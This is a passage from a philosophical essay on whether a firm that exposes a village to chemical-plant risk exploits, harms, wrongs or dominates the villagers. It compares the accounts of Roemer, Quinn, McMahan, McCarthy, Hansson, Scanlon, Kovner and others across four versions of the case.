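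To exploit the people it exposes to risk, an imposer must gain unfairly from them, even if it already believes that its gains wrong them. Ferguson describes exploitation in terms of transactions, but he writes of slaveholders' transactions with slaves, so a transaction in his sense doesn't need two willing parties. However, slaves hand over labour, and it is unclear what the villagers hand over.

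### Is every profitable wrong exploitation?

The main objection to a wide definition of exploitation is that it counts robbers as exploiters. Steiner excludes them by restricting exploitation to exchanges. Vrousalis, whose own account ties exploitation to domination, makes the same objection: "Robbers rob." A runner who wins a race by cheating also gains at the loser's expense, but it would be odd for the loser to complain of exploitation, and a term that covered robbery and cheating as well would explain very little.

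A wide definition excludes wrongs that bring no gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts medical students whose teachers insult them with interns who work long hours for low pay. The insults are abuse and bring the teachers no gain, whereas the interns might be exploited, since hospitals or patients may gain from their low-paid work. This only partly answers the objection, which was about wrongs that do bring a gain.

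Slavery provides a stronger reply. If robbery isn't exploitation because we already have a word for it, then by the same reasoning slavery isn't exploitation either. Yet we say that enslavers exploit the people they enslave, and Ferguson remarks that exploitation is only one of the wrongs of slavery. The critic could answer that slavery is a continuing relationship in which one person lives off another, while a robbery is brief. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't clearly exclude version 2, where the firm may endanger the same people for decades.

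The best reply is that the firm's gain sometimes gives people a further complaint, beyond the harm and the lack of consent. Suppose a second firm carelessly stores chemicals and exposes a similar village to the same risk, but earns nothing from it. Both villages have lost 2 million in prospects, and nobody asked either of them. If each firm now pays its village 2 million, the second village has no further complaint about money, but the first can still ask why the firm should keep the remaining 8 million it made from something it had no permission to do. Anyone who thinks this is a fair question believes that the profit matters morally, and "recklessness" or "harm" does not explain why.

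There is less need for this extra complaint in an ordinary theft, because returning the wallet usually removes the thief's gain as well as the victim's loss. The firm that endangers a village takes no object it could return, so the rules about theft do not tell us what should happen to its profit, though a theory of exploitation might. Critics of such a theory can still deny that the village has any claim once the firm has covered the village's loss, but that is a disagreement about what the firm owes, not about what "exploitation" means.

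The reply makes the charge of exploitation depend on profit, which is awkward when the profit is uncertain. Suppose the firm expects to earn 10 million but the market collapses and it earns nothing. Vrousalis requires that the exploiter actually benefit, because otherwise we couldn't distinguish exploiting someone from trying to. The encyclopedia leaves it open whether a sweatshop owner exploits his workers if their product turns out to be worthless. For imposed risks, it seems arbitrary to count the harm the villagers might suffer but only the profit the firm actually makes. If the chance of harm is enough to give the villagers a complaint, the firm's chance of profit is arguably enough to make that complaint one of exploitation.

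### How much depends on the word

Part of the dispute is only about terminology. The encyclopedia's earlier edition considers a proposal to reserve "exploitation" for harmful cases and says this would change nothing, because we would still have to ask whether some mutually beneficial deals are wrong and why. The same is true if Steiner reserves the word for exchanges. We could call version 2 "profiting from endangerment", but we would still have to ask whether the profit makes the wrong worse, whether the firm may keep it, and whether investors and customers share the blame.

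Ordinary philosophical usage is not much of a guide either, because it partly reflects the examples philosophers have chosen. Snyder (2024), in *Exploitation without Fairness*, reports that accounts based on the fairness of individual transactions have dominated applied ethics. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) argues that applied philosophers have often defined exploitation too narrowly, as a feature of particular transactions. It is about unjust social structures rather than risk, so it does not show that the villagers are exploited. But if philosophers developed the concept using examples about wages and prices, it is not surprising that it fits the case of a dangerous plant badly.

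Ferguson argues that, for moral analysis, it matters little whether "exploitation" covers harmful or nonconsensual cases, because their wrongness is less puzzling. This is right about version 2 if we only want to know whether the firm acts wrongly. It is less convincing for version 4, where the village gains 4 million in prospects and the only obvious fault is that nobody asked the villagers. The wide definitions differ on this case. Goodin might still object that the firm used its power over people who couldn't refuse, although it paid as much as Nash's solution would have given them. Hartsock and Roark would have to explain how the firm gained at the village's expense when the village's prospects improved. On Ferguson's definition, the firm exploits the village only if the division is unfair and the firm believes, or is at fault for not believing, that keeping 4 million wrongs the village.

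## Does the imposer gain from the exposed, or only despite them?

In version 2, the plant would earn the same 10 million if the village were empty, so the profit doesn't seem to come from the villagers, although they bear the danger.

In the standard cases of exploitation, the exploiter would lose out if the victim were absent. The water seller needs the lost hiker to have someone to charge $1,000, and a sweatshop needs workers to produce anything. The firm, however, would lose nothing if the village were empty. So if exploiting people means getting something out of them, the firm seems to exploit nobody, however reckless or callous it may be.

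### Means and side effects

The objection draws on a distinction from the ethics of killing. The doctrine of double effect holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of achieving something good is sometimes permissible, even though causing the same harm as a means would be wrong (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). In the usual illustration, one pilot bombs a city so that the enemy government, afraid of more slaughter, will surrender. Another bombs a military base, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. Many people think the first pilot does something worse, even if both kill the same number, because only his plan uses the civilians.

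McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, discusses a problem raised by Jonathan Bennett. A pilot who bombs a city to make its government surrender needs the civilians only to seem dead until it does, so strictly speaking he may not intend their deaths. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, therefore asked instead whether someone deliberately involves people in a plan that works through their involvement, and whether this harms them. The pilot involves the civilians in this way whether or not he wants them dead. Quinn thought such choices harder to justify because they offensively presume that the victim is available for one's purposes.

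Quinn's version is useful for thinking about risk because people who impose risks rarely want the accident. The firm would much prefer that nobody died. Quinn's test is whether the firm's plan works by involving the villagers, and in version 2 it doesn't.

Quinn also distinguished opportunistic agency, in which the agent benefits from the victim's presence, from eliminative agency, in which the agent removes an obstacle that the victim presents. McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, imagines a man fleeing a murderer across a narrow, wobbly bridge on which a walker is standing. If the man shakes the bridge to tip her off, he is removing an obstacle. If he simply runs across, foreseeing that she will fall, her death is a side effect. In both cases, he would have been better off with an empty bridge. If he instead uses her as a shield, he acts opportunistically, because he needs her there.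 Helen Frowe calls opportunistic harming "exploitative".

A firm could endanger a village in any of these ways. It might leak gas to drive people off a site it wants, which would be eliminative. It might build beside a village to study what low doses of a chemical do to people, which would be opportunistic. Or it might choose an inhabited valley because the government pays for fire services wherever voters live, in which case the firm would earn less if the valley were empty, since it would have to pay for its own. In Version 2, the firm doesn't gain from the villagers' presence, so the danger is a side effect.

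The imposer's intention can matter even when the odds stay the same. In one of McMahan's examples, a man asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows, ignoring a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike the uncle. In another, the man makes the same request because he hopes lightning will strike his uncle and he will inherit. A firm that had secretly insured the villagers' lives for its own benefit would resemble the man who hopes to inherit. The firm in version 2 is more like the man who ignores the risk, except that the uncle, unlike the villagers, could have refused.

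Calling the danger a side effect supports the claim that the firm doesn't use the villagers, but it doesn't excuse the firm. McMahan thinks it is normally wrong to run across the bridge to save only your own life if doing so kills the walker, even as a side effect. The firm imposes a much smaller chance of death, but it does so to make money rather than to save a life.

### When nobody needs the victims

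The sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2004) defines exploitation so that the exploiter needs the victim. Exploiters are better off because other people are worse off, they exclude those people from productive resources, and they take the fruits of their labour. If only the first two conditions hold, Wright calls the result "nonexploitative economic oppression". In his example, European settlers took land from indigenous people in both South Africa and North America, but came to depend on indigenous farm workers and miners only in South Africa. The North American settlers could presumably have prospered just as well on an empty continent.

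People whom the powerful do not need can be in great danger. Exploiters want their victims alive and working, and workers can resist by withholding effort. Wright points out that settlers who wanted only the land could respond to resistance with genocide. The villagers in version 2 cannot go on strike against the plant, and if they all left in protest, the firm would lose nothing. The empty-village test may show that "exploitation" is the wrong charge, but it doesn't show that the right charge is less serious.

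### Roemer's withdrawal test

The economist John Roemer proposed a more exact test of who gains from whom. He asked how a group's members, and everyone else, would fare if the group withdrew from the economy. The final version of his test has four conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The result for version 2 depends on how the villagers withdraw.

| Condition | The villagers move away | The villagers stay, with a right to be free of the risk |
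|---|---|---|
| The villagers would be better off withdrawing | Yes, if moving costs them less than 2 million | Yes, they no longer lose 2 million |
| The firm would then be worse off | No, it still gains 10 million | Yes, it gains nothing if it stops and at most 8 million if it pays |
| The firm dominates the villagers | Arguable | Arguable |
| The firm would be worse off if it withdrew with only what it owns | No, if it can use an empty valley for free | Yes, if it must keep the danger on its own land |

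Roemer required the other side to lose from the withdrawal so that the test would identify exploitation by people and not by nature. People who live below a volcano might also be better off elsewhere, but nobody loses when they leave. If the villagers can withdraw only by moving away, the plant's owners lose nothing either, so the villagers don't count as exploited under the test.

People can withdraw without leaving, however. To test whether lords exploited serfs, Roemer supposed that the serfs withdrew with their own land and labour. They would stay on their family plots, consume as much as before and stop working for the lord. To test whether capitalists exploit workers, he supposed that the workers withdrew with an equal share of society's transferable productive property, most of which they don't currently own. By the same method, the villagers could stay at home and withdraw with a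 right to be free of the risk. The firm would then have to close the plant or get their agreement.

The condition about the firm withdrawing is close to the empty-village test, since both concern how the firm would do without the villagers. If the firm could move to an empty valley at no cost, it would do as well as it does now. But under the withdrawal condition it can take only what it owns, which is the plant and the ground beneath it. To keep every accident on its own land, it would have to contain the danger or buy a wide strip around the plant, and either would cost money. The empty-village test therefore gives the firm something it would otherwise have to pay for, a place where its accidents hurt nobody.

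So the verdict depends on what the villagers are entitled to take with them. This isn't necessarily a flaw in the test, because Roemer designed it to show when people who disagree about exploitation are comparing the present with different alternatives. But the test cannot prove that the villagers have a right to be free of the risk, and someone who denies that right will suppose that they move away. Roemer also intended his definition for arm's-length economic transactions, so applying it to a firm and a village that have no dealings with each other is a stretch.

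In Jon Elster's example of the puritans and their lazy neighbours, the two groups have no dealings with each other. The case meets all of Roemer's conditions about gains and losses, but the puritans don't seem to exploit anyone.

The condition about domination excludes such cases. Roemer suggested it because of a different example, a society that supports people too ill to work. If the two groups separated, the supporters might be materially better off and the ill would be worse off, but the ill are not exploiters. He admitted the condition seemed ad hoc, because he had no definition of domination.

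Elster's case also shows that needing people is not enough to count as exploiting them, since the puritans need their neighbours. A test based on entitlements gives a more sensible result. The neighbours have no right to make the puritans stop looking at them, so nothing changes if they stay where they are and receive only what they are entitled to. The villagers have a much better claim to be free of danger. But then rights explain the difference between the cases, and calculating who gains and loses adds little.

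### Deals the buyer would rather not have to make

Version 1 gives a more direct reason to distrust the empty-village test. The firm keeps 7.9 million after paying the village, but it would have kept all 10 million if there were no village. So the firm would be better off without the villagers even in version 1, where anyone who thinks the price is too low can say that the firm exploits them. If the test cleared the firm of exploitation in version 2, it would also clear it in version 1.

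The same problem comes up whenever someone buys land cheaply from a desperate owner. If nobody had owned the land, the buyer could have had it for nothing. He doesn't need the owner, but he may still take unfair advantage of her. The empty-village test works well for labour and rescues, where the exploiter needs the person, but badly where the other party wants only something the person has. So for version 2 we need to know whether the villagers have anything the firm uses.

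Robert Nozick suggests an answer in a footnote to his discussion of compensation. He considers whether people who use someone else's property as a resource should pay a market price for it, while those who damage it as a side effect need only compensate the owner for the loss. He rejects the idea because a place to dump side effects is also a resource that people can price and sell. A factory that pours its waste into a neighbour's pond is using the pond, because it saves the cost of disposing of the waste elsewhere, even though another site would have worked as well.

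Dangerous activities also need space. A fireworks maker might pay for a wide strip of land around the works and keep it empty as a safety zone. If a village lies where that strip should be, the firm is using the villagers' surroundings as its safety zone without paying for them.

A critic could reply that using people's land is not the same as using people. If the villagers rent their homes from a landlord in another country, the landlord might collect the price of the land while the tenants bore the danger. The argument therefore needs to rest on a claim that tenants also have. Jonathan Quong has argued that someone who pushes an innocent person out of the way acts opportunistically, because the pusher takes advantage of space to which that person has a claim. Tenants also have a claim to be where they are, so if Quong is right, the firm may be using the villagers when it sends danger into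 their homes. But by this reasoning a great many trespasses would also count as using someone, which would make exploitation much harder to separate from other violations of rights.

### The exposed as unpaid insurers

We can also describe what the villagers supply as insurance, without mentioning land. Suppose the plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident during its lifetime, and the accident would cause losses of 1 billion, including compensation for deaths. The expected loss is 1 million. An insurer that covers many plants might charge 1.5 million to take on the risk. The villagers cannot spread the risk across many plants, which is one reason they would want at least 2 million. If the firm buys no insurance and the villagers cannot sue, they in effect insure the plant without receiving a premium, and part of the firm's profit is a subsidy from them.

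Making the firm legally liable would not end the subsidy, because a firm can pay only what it has. If this one owns 50 million and a court awards the villagers the full billion, they would still bear 950 million of the loss. Given the 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss, they would bear 0.95 million of the 1 million expected loss. Comparing the villagers to insurers also understates what the firm imposes on them, since an insurer risks only money and the villagers risk their lives.

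Skipping such insurance leaves the firm no better off than it would be if the villagers didn't exist, since it would have no need for the insurance in an empty valley. But we don't judge the water seller that way. We compare his price with a fair price for the same hiker.

For version 2, the equivalent comparison is with a case where the same villagers could refuse. They would want at least 2 million. Suppose the firm could instead contain the danger completely for 3 million, so it would never pay them more than that. Then between 2 and 3 million of its 10 million profit comes from their inability to refuse, and the rest comes from the plant.

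### When a saved cost is an advantage taken

Saving a cost doesn't always mean taking advantage of whoever suffers as a result. McMahan describes a passer-by who finds an accident victim. He will die within a day unless she gives first aid immediately, but giving it carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that she will catch a fatal disease. In one version she decides not to help because she wants his organs for two friends who need transplants, and in the other because she thinks the risk to herself is too great. The cautious passer-by spares herself that risk and the man dies, but it would be strange to say that she exploits him.

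Presumably this is because she did not owe him help at that risk. The firm, however, created the danger, and we generally expect people to do more to protect others from dangers they create than to rescue strangers. If the firm owed the villagers protection or payment, the money it saved is a gain at their expense, as Hartsock and Roark's account requires. If it owed them neither, it is more like the cautious passer-by.

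According to Cullity's *Moral Free Riding* (1995), accounts of free riding share the idea of someone who doesn't pay for goods she consumes. A passenger who dodges the fare is an example, and so is the firm if the villagers' safety counts as something it consumes. But one fare dodger usually leaves the other passengers about as well off as before, whereas the firm shifts its burden onto particular people, so the villagers have a stronger complaint than the passengers do.

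Even failing to pay a cost one owes may not be exploitation. A driver who puts off a $300 brake repair endangers pedestrians and saves money he should have spent. He is reckless, but he doesn't seem to exploit them, since he would put off the repair whoever was on the road. A haulage company that skips repairs only where people are too poor to sue comes closer to exploitation, as does a firm that picks a poor village for the same reason.

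Saving a cost therefore looks most like taking advantage of people when the imposer owes them the payment and avoids it because they are weak. The firm in version 2 fits this description if it owes the villagers the money and would have paid a village with good lawyers.

These calculations assume that the firm could have paid to contain or insure the risk. If the danger is impossible to contain and too large for any insurer to cover, no containment cost or premium limits what the villagers could ask for. With a right to refuse, they could demand nearly all of the 10 million, or reject every offer and stop the plant. The firm's entire profit then depends on not having to ask them.

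## If the exposed are not exploited, are they harmed or wronged in another way?

Suppose a drunk driver narrowly misses a pedestrian, who never notices the car. The driver gains nothing from the pedestrian, so she doesn't exploit him, but most people would say that she wrongs him. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, uses this as an example of a pure risk, one that leads to no injury and that the person exposed knows nothing about. If the plant in version 2 runs for thirty years without an accident and the villagers never learn of the danger, they too have borne only a pure risk. They may still have a complaint against the firm, even if it didn't exploit them.

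The simplest complaint would be that the exposure itself harmed the people exposed. If it did, that would matter in practice, because many people think wrongdoers owe compensation only to those they have harmed.

### Is exposure a harm in itself?

On the narrowest view, only bad outcomes such as injury and death harm people. If the villagers find out about the danger, fear and falling house prices can also harm them, but the mere chance of an accident does not.

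Finkelstein (2003) holds in *Is Risk a Harm?* that exposure to risk harms people by making their prospects worse. Rowe quotes her as writing that people "have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks". On Finkelstein's view, imposing a risk damages that interest and immediately lowers the victim's welfare, even if no injury follows.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks the harm is a loss of autonomy. He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap on a path. Even if nobody steps in the trap, walkers can no longer use the path safely. He relies on Joseph Raz's idea that people need an adequate range of worthwhile options to run their own lives, and he thinks a risk can narrow that range without anyone noticing.

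| What harms people? | Does the firm harm unhurt villagers in version 2? | Does it harm villagers in version 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Only bad outcomes | No | Only if there is an accident |
| Worse prospects | Yes, by 2 million in total | Not overall |
| Fewer safe options | Yes, if too few are left | Depends on what the money lets them do |

In version 3, the payment of 2 million makes up for the villagers' worse prospects. Finkelstein could say that the firm doesn't harm the villagers, or that it harms them and then compensates them. For Oberdiek, prospects as good as before may not be enough. A family whose share is large enough to move away gets a safe home back, but a family whose share is too small has more money and still can't live safely in its own house.

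Perry, in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights*, denies that imposing a risk is a harm in itself. He argues that science alone can't tell us how large a risk the firm has imposed, because we must also assume something about what the firm ought to have known, which is partly a moral question. Suppose accidents kill one in 10,000 people who live beside chemical plants, but only one in 100,000 of those who live beside plants with modern valves. A villager beside a modern plant belongs to both groups. Which figure measures her risk depends on whether we think the firm should have known about the valves, whereas the severity of a burn doesn't depend on how we describe it.

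Perry also objects that people can prefer almost anything, so on Finkelstein's view a villager who enjoyed danger would not be harmed by it. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, thinks Finkelstein can accept this, since a theory that bases welfare on people's desires will give different answers for different people. He objects instead that we usually want to avoid risks only because we want to avoid injuries. If a man wants snow so that he can ski, and then never goes skiing, the snowfall does him no good. Similarly, if a villager wants to be free of risk only because she wants to stay alive, Bowen would say she loses nothing as long as she survives.

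Bowen supports this with a case similar to version 3. A woman knows that if she gets hurt, she will receive enough compensation to leave her as well off as if nothing had happened. He thinks it would be odd for her still to mind the risk for its own sake. The villagers differ because they are paid in advance and no payment can make up for dying. They have an ordinary reason to mind the risk, but the reason is that they might die, so the example still counts against the idea that the exposure itself harms them.

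Another difficulty with counting risk as a harm arises if the injury happens. Bowen imagines two people, one with a 50% chance of getting an electric shock and the other with a 25% chance of getting the same shock. Suppose the shock does 100 units of harm, and the risk of it does 50 units to the first person and 25 to the second. If both get the shock, the totals are 150 and 125, although the two people seem to have suffered equally. Finkelstein answers that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so both totals are 100. But then the shock adds only 50 units for the first person and 75 for the second. It is hard to see why the same shock should make less difference to the person who was more likely to get it.

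Rowe asks how a chance could affect anyone's interests. In his example, a machine spins twenty lottery balls and will fire a gun at a man on a bench if it draws number 13. Suppose a perfect predictor knows that it will draw a different ball. Someone looking after the man's interests who knew of this prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk. Stefánsson replies in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* that there was no risk in this case, because he understands objective probability as the best judgement anyone could make with all the relevant facts. If perfect prediction is possible, the man's chance of being shot was zero. If it isn't, the chance may be real, and it can make the man less safe without his knowing, just as hot weather can make it unsafe to go for a run.

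Stefánsson's reply allows that risk may be a harm, but it does little to explain why the firm's decision seems bad. If someone with complete knowledge of the plant could have predicted that its tanks would hold, the villagers faced no objective risk and the exposure did not harm them. But the firm lacked that knowledge when it went ahead, and its decision seems equally bad whether or not such a prediction was possible.

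Oberdiek's view does not easily explain why it is wrong to impose risks on people who have few choices to lose. Bowen points out that playing Russian roulette on a baby would clearly be wrong, even though a baby has no autonomy to frustrate. A commentary on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, compares two threats to a man sitting in a chair. A gun will kill him only if he sits still, while a device will kill him if he moves at all. The device closes off every option but one and the gun closes off only one, so on Oberdiek's view the device seems much worse. This is hard to accept, because the gun threatens what the man is actually doing. Similarly, the plant may make only one option unsafe for the villagers, but that option is staying at home.

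The narrow view that only outcomes do harm therefore has the fewest problems. It also resembles the law of negligence, under which people exposed to a risk have no claim unless they are actually harmed, although *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Ronen Perry, 2022) challenges that rule. But the view doesn't explain what the drunk driver did wrong.

Counting exposure as a harm might not explain why imposing a risk is wrong either. In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, Barbara Fried (2012) argues that a test of harm cannot separate acceptable from unacceptable risks among acts that could harm others. If exposure were a harm, careful drivers would also harm pedestrians, though less than drunk drivers do. We would still need to explain why careful driving is permissible and drunk driving is not.

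### A right not to be put at risk

The most direct explanation is that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. McCarthy (1997) defends this claim, which he calls the Risk Thesis, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*. The thesis explains why playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person is wrong even if the gun doesn't fire.

The obvious difficulty for the Risk Thesis is that ordinary life is full of small risks. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson rejected the thesis partly because it implies that driving past someone infringes her rights, even if the chance of killing her is tiny. If infringing a right were always wrong, almost all driving would be wrong.

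McCarthy replies that imposing a risk without consent isn't always wrong, using Thomson's own ideas to show why. Suppose you are away on holiday and I need a little of your medicine to save my life. You own the medicine, so I infringe your right by taking it, and I owe you compensation afterwards. But I may take it, because the good it does far outweighs the burden on you. I couldn't take it if you needed it to save your own life. McCarthy treats risks the same way, measuring the burden by the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. The pleasure of a Sunday drive can justify a one-in-a-million risk to someone who lives near the road. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting an injured person to hospital. Some risks, such as those from high doses of radiation, are so great that normally no benefit to others could justify them.

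McCarthy rejects the simpler view that people have a right only against high risks, and concludes that small risks infringe rights too. Suppose a man can dump a dangerous chemical in a pond, giving one neighbour a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, or in a river, giving each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. If only the first risk counts as high, the simpler view implies that using the pond infringes a right and using the river doesn't. But if the risks in the river are independent, the chance that at least one person will die is about 63%.

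Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, doubts that rights can be so easy to override. Making toast creates a minute risk of a fire that kills a neighbour. If the neighbour has a right against that risk, a wish for toast instead of bread is enough to outweigh it, and a right so easily outweighed seems to be worth little. McCarthy answers that infringements can be trivial, and that this seems odd only because we still half believe that rights are absolute.

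Smith's second objection is harder to answer. Suppose there are 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, and only one of them is loaded, with a single bullet. A man picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at his neighbour. Her chance of dying is one in 600,000, which could be lower than the risk from many ordinary activities, but what he does is plainly wrong. McCarthy explains such cases by the man's intentions, since he means to endanger her and a driver doesn't. Smith then supposes that the man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him a slice of toast if he will fire the gun. He now wants only the toast, but his act is hardly any better. Smith thinks the solution is a concept of risk linked to what is normal instead of what is probable.

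The plant falls between the toast and roulette examples, since it produces 10 million but burdens the village by 2 million. McCarthy doesn't say what ratio of benefit to burden is high enough. But he holds that someone who may permissibly infringe a right should normally ask first, unless asking would be too difficult. A driver can't ask everyone along the road, but the firm can easily ask one village, as it does in version 1. In versions 2, 3 and 4 it therefore wrongs the villagers by not asking, even if McCarthy's test would have allowed it to go ahead after they refused.

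Payment does little about this. On McCarthy's account, the imposer owes compensation because it has infringed a right, so paying that compensation can't show that there was no infringement. If I take your medicine while you are out and pay you for it when you get home, I have still taken it without asking. The firm in version 3 pays what it owes and the firm in version 4 pays more, but neither has asked the villagers. Subtracting the money from the burden would make going ahead easier to justify, but the firms would still have the same reason to ask.

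McCarthy thinks that for most risks a guarantee works better than payment in advance. The imposer pays only if someone gets hurt, but then makes up the whole loss. A one-in-10,000 risk leads to about one payment for every 10,000 impositions, and nobody has to work out the probability. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend McCarthy's broader idea that liability is fundamentally for imposing risks, not for causing harm. The guarantee works well for broken windows but badly for the plant, because nobody can make up the loss to a villager who has died.

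Bowen's own explanation of the right makes payment matter even less. He borrows the philosopher Timothy Williamson's comparison of a ball at the bottom of a hole with a ball balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither has fallen, but the second could easily fall. Bowen suggests that people have a right not to be put in the second ball's position, where they could easily have suffered serious harm. The 6 million in version 4 makes the villagers richer without making the plant any less likely to explode.

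### A fair share of the risks

Driving is a problem for the rights view partly because we have considered just one driver and one person by the road. Over a lifetime, most people both create and bear risks. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, criticises Robert Nozick for treating each risky act as an isolated event between two people. Rabinowitz would judge public rules about risk by their overall results for everyone in an area, and use democratic principles to decide who may make those rules.

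In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher proposed judging the fairness of a risk by whether it is reciprocal. Two motorists on the same road endanger each other about equally, whereas a pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no comparable risk to him. Fletcher argued that injured people should receive compensation when the risk to them was greater in degree and different in kind from the risks they imposed in return. The villagers impose nothing like the danger of an explosion on the firm, so the risk is nonreciprocal in all four versions.

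However, reciprocity can't be all that matters. If two neighbours carelessly store explosives next to each other's houses, they impose equal risks on each other, but both should stop. Fletcher could reply that his theory is about who should pay for injuries, and that we need another standard for which risks people may take.

Charles Fried, also a legal scholar, suggested such a standard in 1970. He imagined that people who live together contribute to a common pool of risk, from which each may draw for serious enough purposes. We let others endanger us a little by driving, and they let us do the same. Someone who drives an injured person to hospital may draw more, and someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour may draw nothing.

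But equal permission can be worth very different amounts to different people. The villagers may be as free as the firm to build a chemical plant, but they can't afford one. A defender of the pool might say that they benefit when others use the permission, for instance by buying cheap fertiliser. The argument then depends on who gets the benefits as well as on mutual permission.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risks by others, which other considerations can override. He calls the question of when they do the "exemption problem" (quoted in Knutsson 2025, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*). His answer is that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, a pedestrian who never drives may still gain from a system that allows ambulances,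 buses and delivery vans.

On this principle, sharing the benefits makes a difference. Of the versions without consent, only version 4 works to the village's advantage, since the village loses out in version 2 and breaks even in version 3. A rule requiring every such firm to share its surplus with its neighbours might be part of a social system, though a single generous payment is not one.

The rule would also have to specify how the money is divided, since Hansson's condition applies to each person, not to the village as a whole. Suppose there are 100 villagers. The ten who live by the fence each bear a burden worth 100,000, and the other 90 bear about 11,000 each, for a total of about 2 million. If the village divides the 6 million equally, everyone gets 60,000, and the ten by the fence are each 40,000 worse off than with no plant. If the village first covers each person's burden and then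 divides the remaining 4 million equally, everyone is 40,000 better off than with no plant.

The firm in version 2 could appeal to Hansson's principle in its defence. A system can benefit a person overall even if one part of it is bad for her, and the villagers buy many goods whose production endangers other people. The firm could therefore argue that it need not pay them separately. But the system must also be equitable. If firms usually build beside poor villages and sell mostly to rich cities, the villagers may gain something from the system and still bear far more than their share of its dangers. The firm's defence is much stronger if every community hosts some dangerous activity.

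The kind of benefit the risk makes possible may also matter. Knutsson finds it especially hard to justify exposing someone to a risk of great harm to give someone else a pure benefit, one that relieves nothing bad. He would accept a slightly greater danger to pedestrians to save a patient from chronic pain, but not to make someone's pleasure more intense. By the same reasoning, a plant that makes medicine is easier to defend than one that makes perfume, even if both pay the village the same amount.

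None of these views gives a strong reason to object to version 4 simply because the firm didn't ask for consent. If both the shares and the system are fair, the remaining complaint must rest on something else, such as Rabinowitz's requirement that the rules themselves have a democratic origin.

### What each villager could reject

Scanlon also considers people one at a time. In his contractualism, we judge a principle by whether people could reasonably reject it. We compare the strongest complaint any individual has against the principle with the complaints others would have against the alternatives. We don't add up small complaints on one side to outweigh a large one on the other.

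For risks, the result depends on whether we discount a complaint by the probability of the harm. The philosopher Johann Frick, who defends an ex ante version of contractualism, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. Frick thinks we may choose the second vaccine because we can justify the choice to each child in terms of that child's own prospects. On an ex post view, a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg, which counts in favour of the first vaccine.

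In Frick's example, the children who take the risk also stand to gain. In version 2 the villagers take the risk and the firm gains, so the risk can't be justified to any villager by her own prospects. Suppose a single person owns the firm. The villagers can reasonably reject a principle that lets him keep everything, because they can propose one that lets him build if he covers each person's burden. He would still gain 8 million, and they would be no worse off in prospects. He might say that his complaint is the strongest because forbidding the plant would cost him 10 million, a far larger burden than the plant places on any one villager, but the villagers' principle doesn't forbid the plant.

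Version 3 follows this alternative principle if the payments match the burdens. On the ex ante view, the villagers then have no complaint about their prospects, and in version 4 they have a reason to welcome the plant. The ten people by the fence still have a complaint if their neighbours insist on equal shares. On the ex post view, we also have to consider the complaint of a villager who dies, and 60,000 does very little to address it. Endörfer argues that what contractualists think we owe to people severely harmed by useful but risky activities depends directly on whether they accept the ex ante or the ex post view.

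Critics of the ex ante view worry that it makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose the firm knows that its plant will fatally poison exactly one of the 100 villagers but doesn't know which one. Each has a 1% chance of being the victim, and a large enough payment might make that risk worth taking. If a cheap blood test could identify the victim, she could reject the plan outright. The firm would then have a reason not to test, although the plan kills one person either way. A defender could reply that the villagers would also reject a principle that let firms skip cheap tests that would reveal important information. This is a good reply when a test exists, but without one, the ex ante view still permits a plan that is certain to kill someone.

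Even if the firm pays the villagers, perhaps it should also have asked them first. Scanlon holds that people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices, so a villager could object to a principle that allowed firms to pay without asking, even if the payment was generous. Her objection is fairly strong in the plant case because the firm could easily ask. It would be weaker if the firm had to get permission from millions of people, any one of whom could refuse.

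### Power over the village

Kovner (2018) argues in *Imposing Risks* that earlier writers focused too much on how risk affects an individual's state of mind, resources, interests or autonomy. Putting people at risk can also corrupt their relationship with the imposer, and Kovner discusses two ways this can happen, domination and exploitation.

The idea of domination comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness could end at any time. The firm has similar power if nobody can make it run the plant safely. Every year it decides whether to replace old valves and how many night staff to employ, and the villagers' lives depend on those decisions.

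One might object that the firm already had this power before it built anything. If the law allowed it to put a plant beside any village, it dominated all of them, and the villages it left alone could make the same complaint as the one it endangered. But while a firm that could build anywhere has a general power over everyone, once it builds, one village depends every day on how the firm runs the plant. Another objection concerns a person who plays roulette on a sleeping stranger and then disappears. He does something terrible, but it is a stretch to say that he and the stranger have a corrupt relation. Kovner claims only that imposing risks can create such relations, so this case needn't be one of them.

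Money doesn't remove that dependence. In versions 3 and 4 the firm decides alone whether to build and how much to pay. If it paid the 6 million in yearly instalments that it could stop at any time, the villagers might become more reluctant to complain about the valves. An independent inspector with the authority to close the plant would reduce the firm's power over them, even if they received no money.

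Kovner's other corrupt relation is exploitation itself, the unfair use of another person's vulnerability, so the relational view is less of an alternative to exploitation than the other three views are. It also makes payment more relevant. If the firm in version 2 uses the villagers' weakness to keep money it should have paid them, paying them the 6 million in version 4 may end the unfair advantage but leave the firm just as free to neglect the valves.

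## Does payment turn an imposition into a kind of deal?

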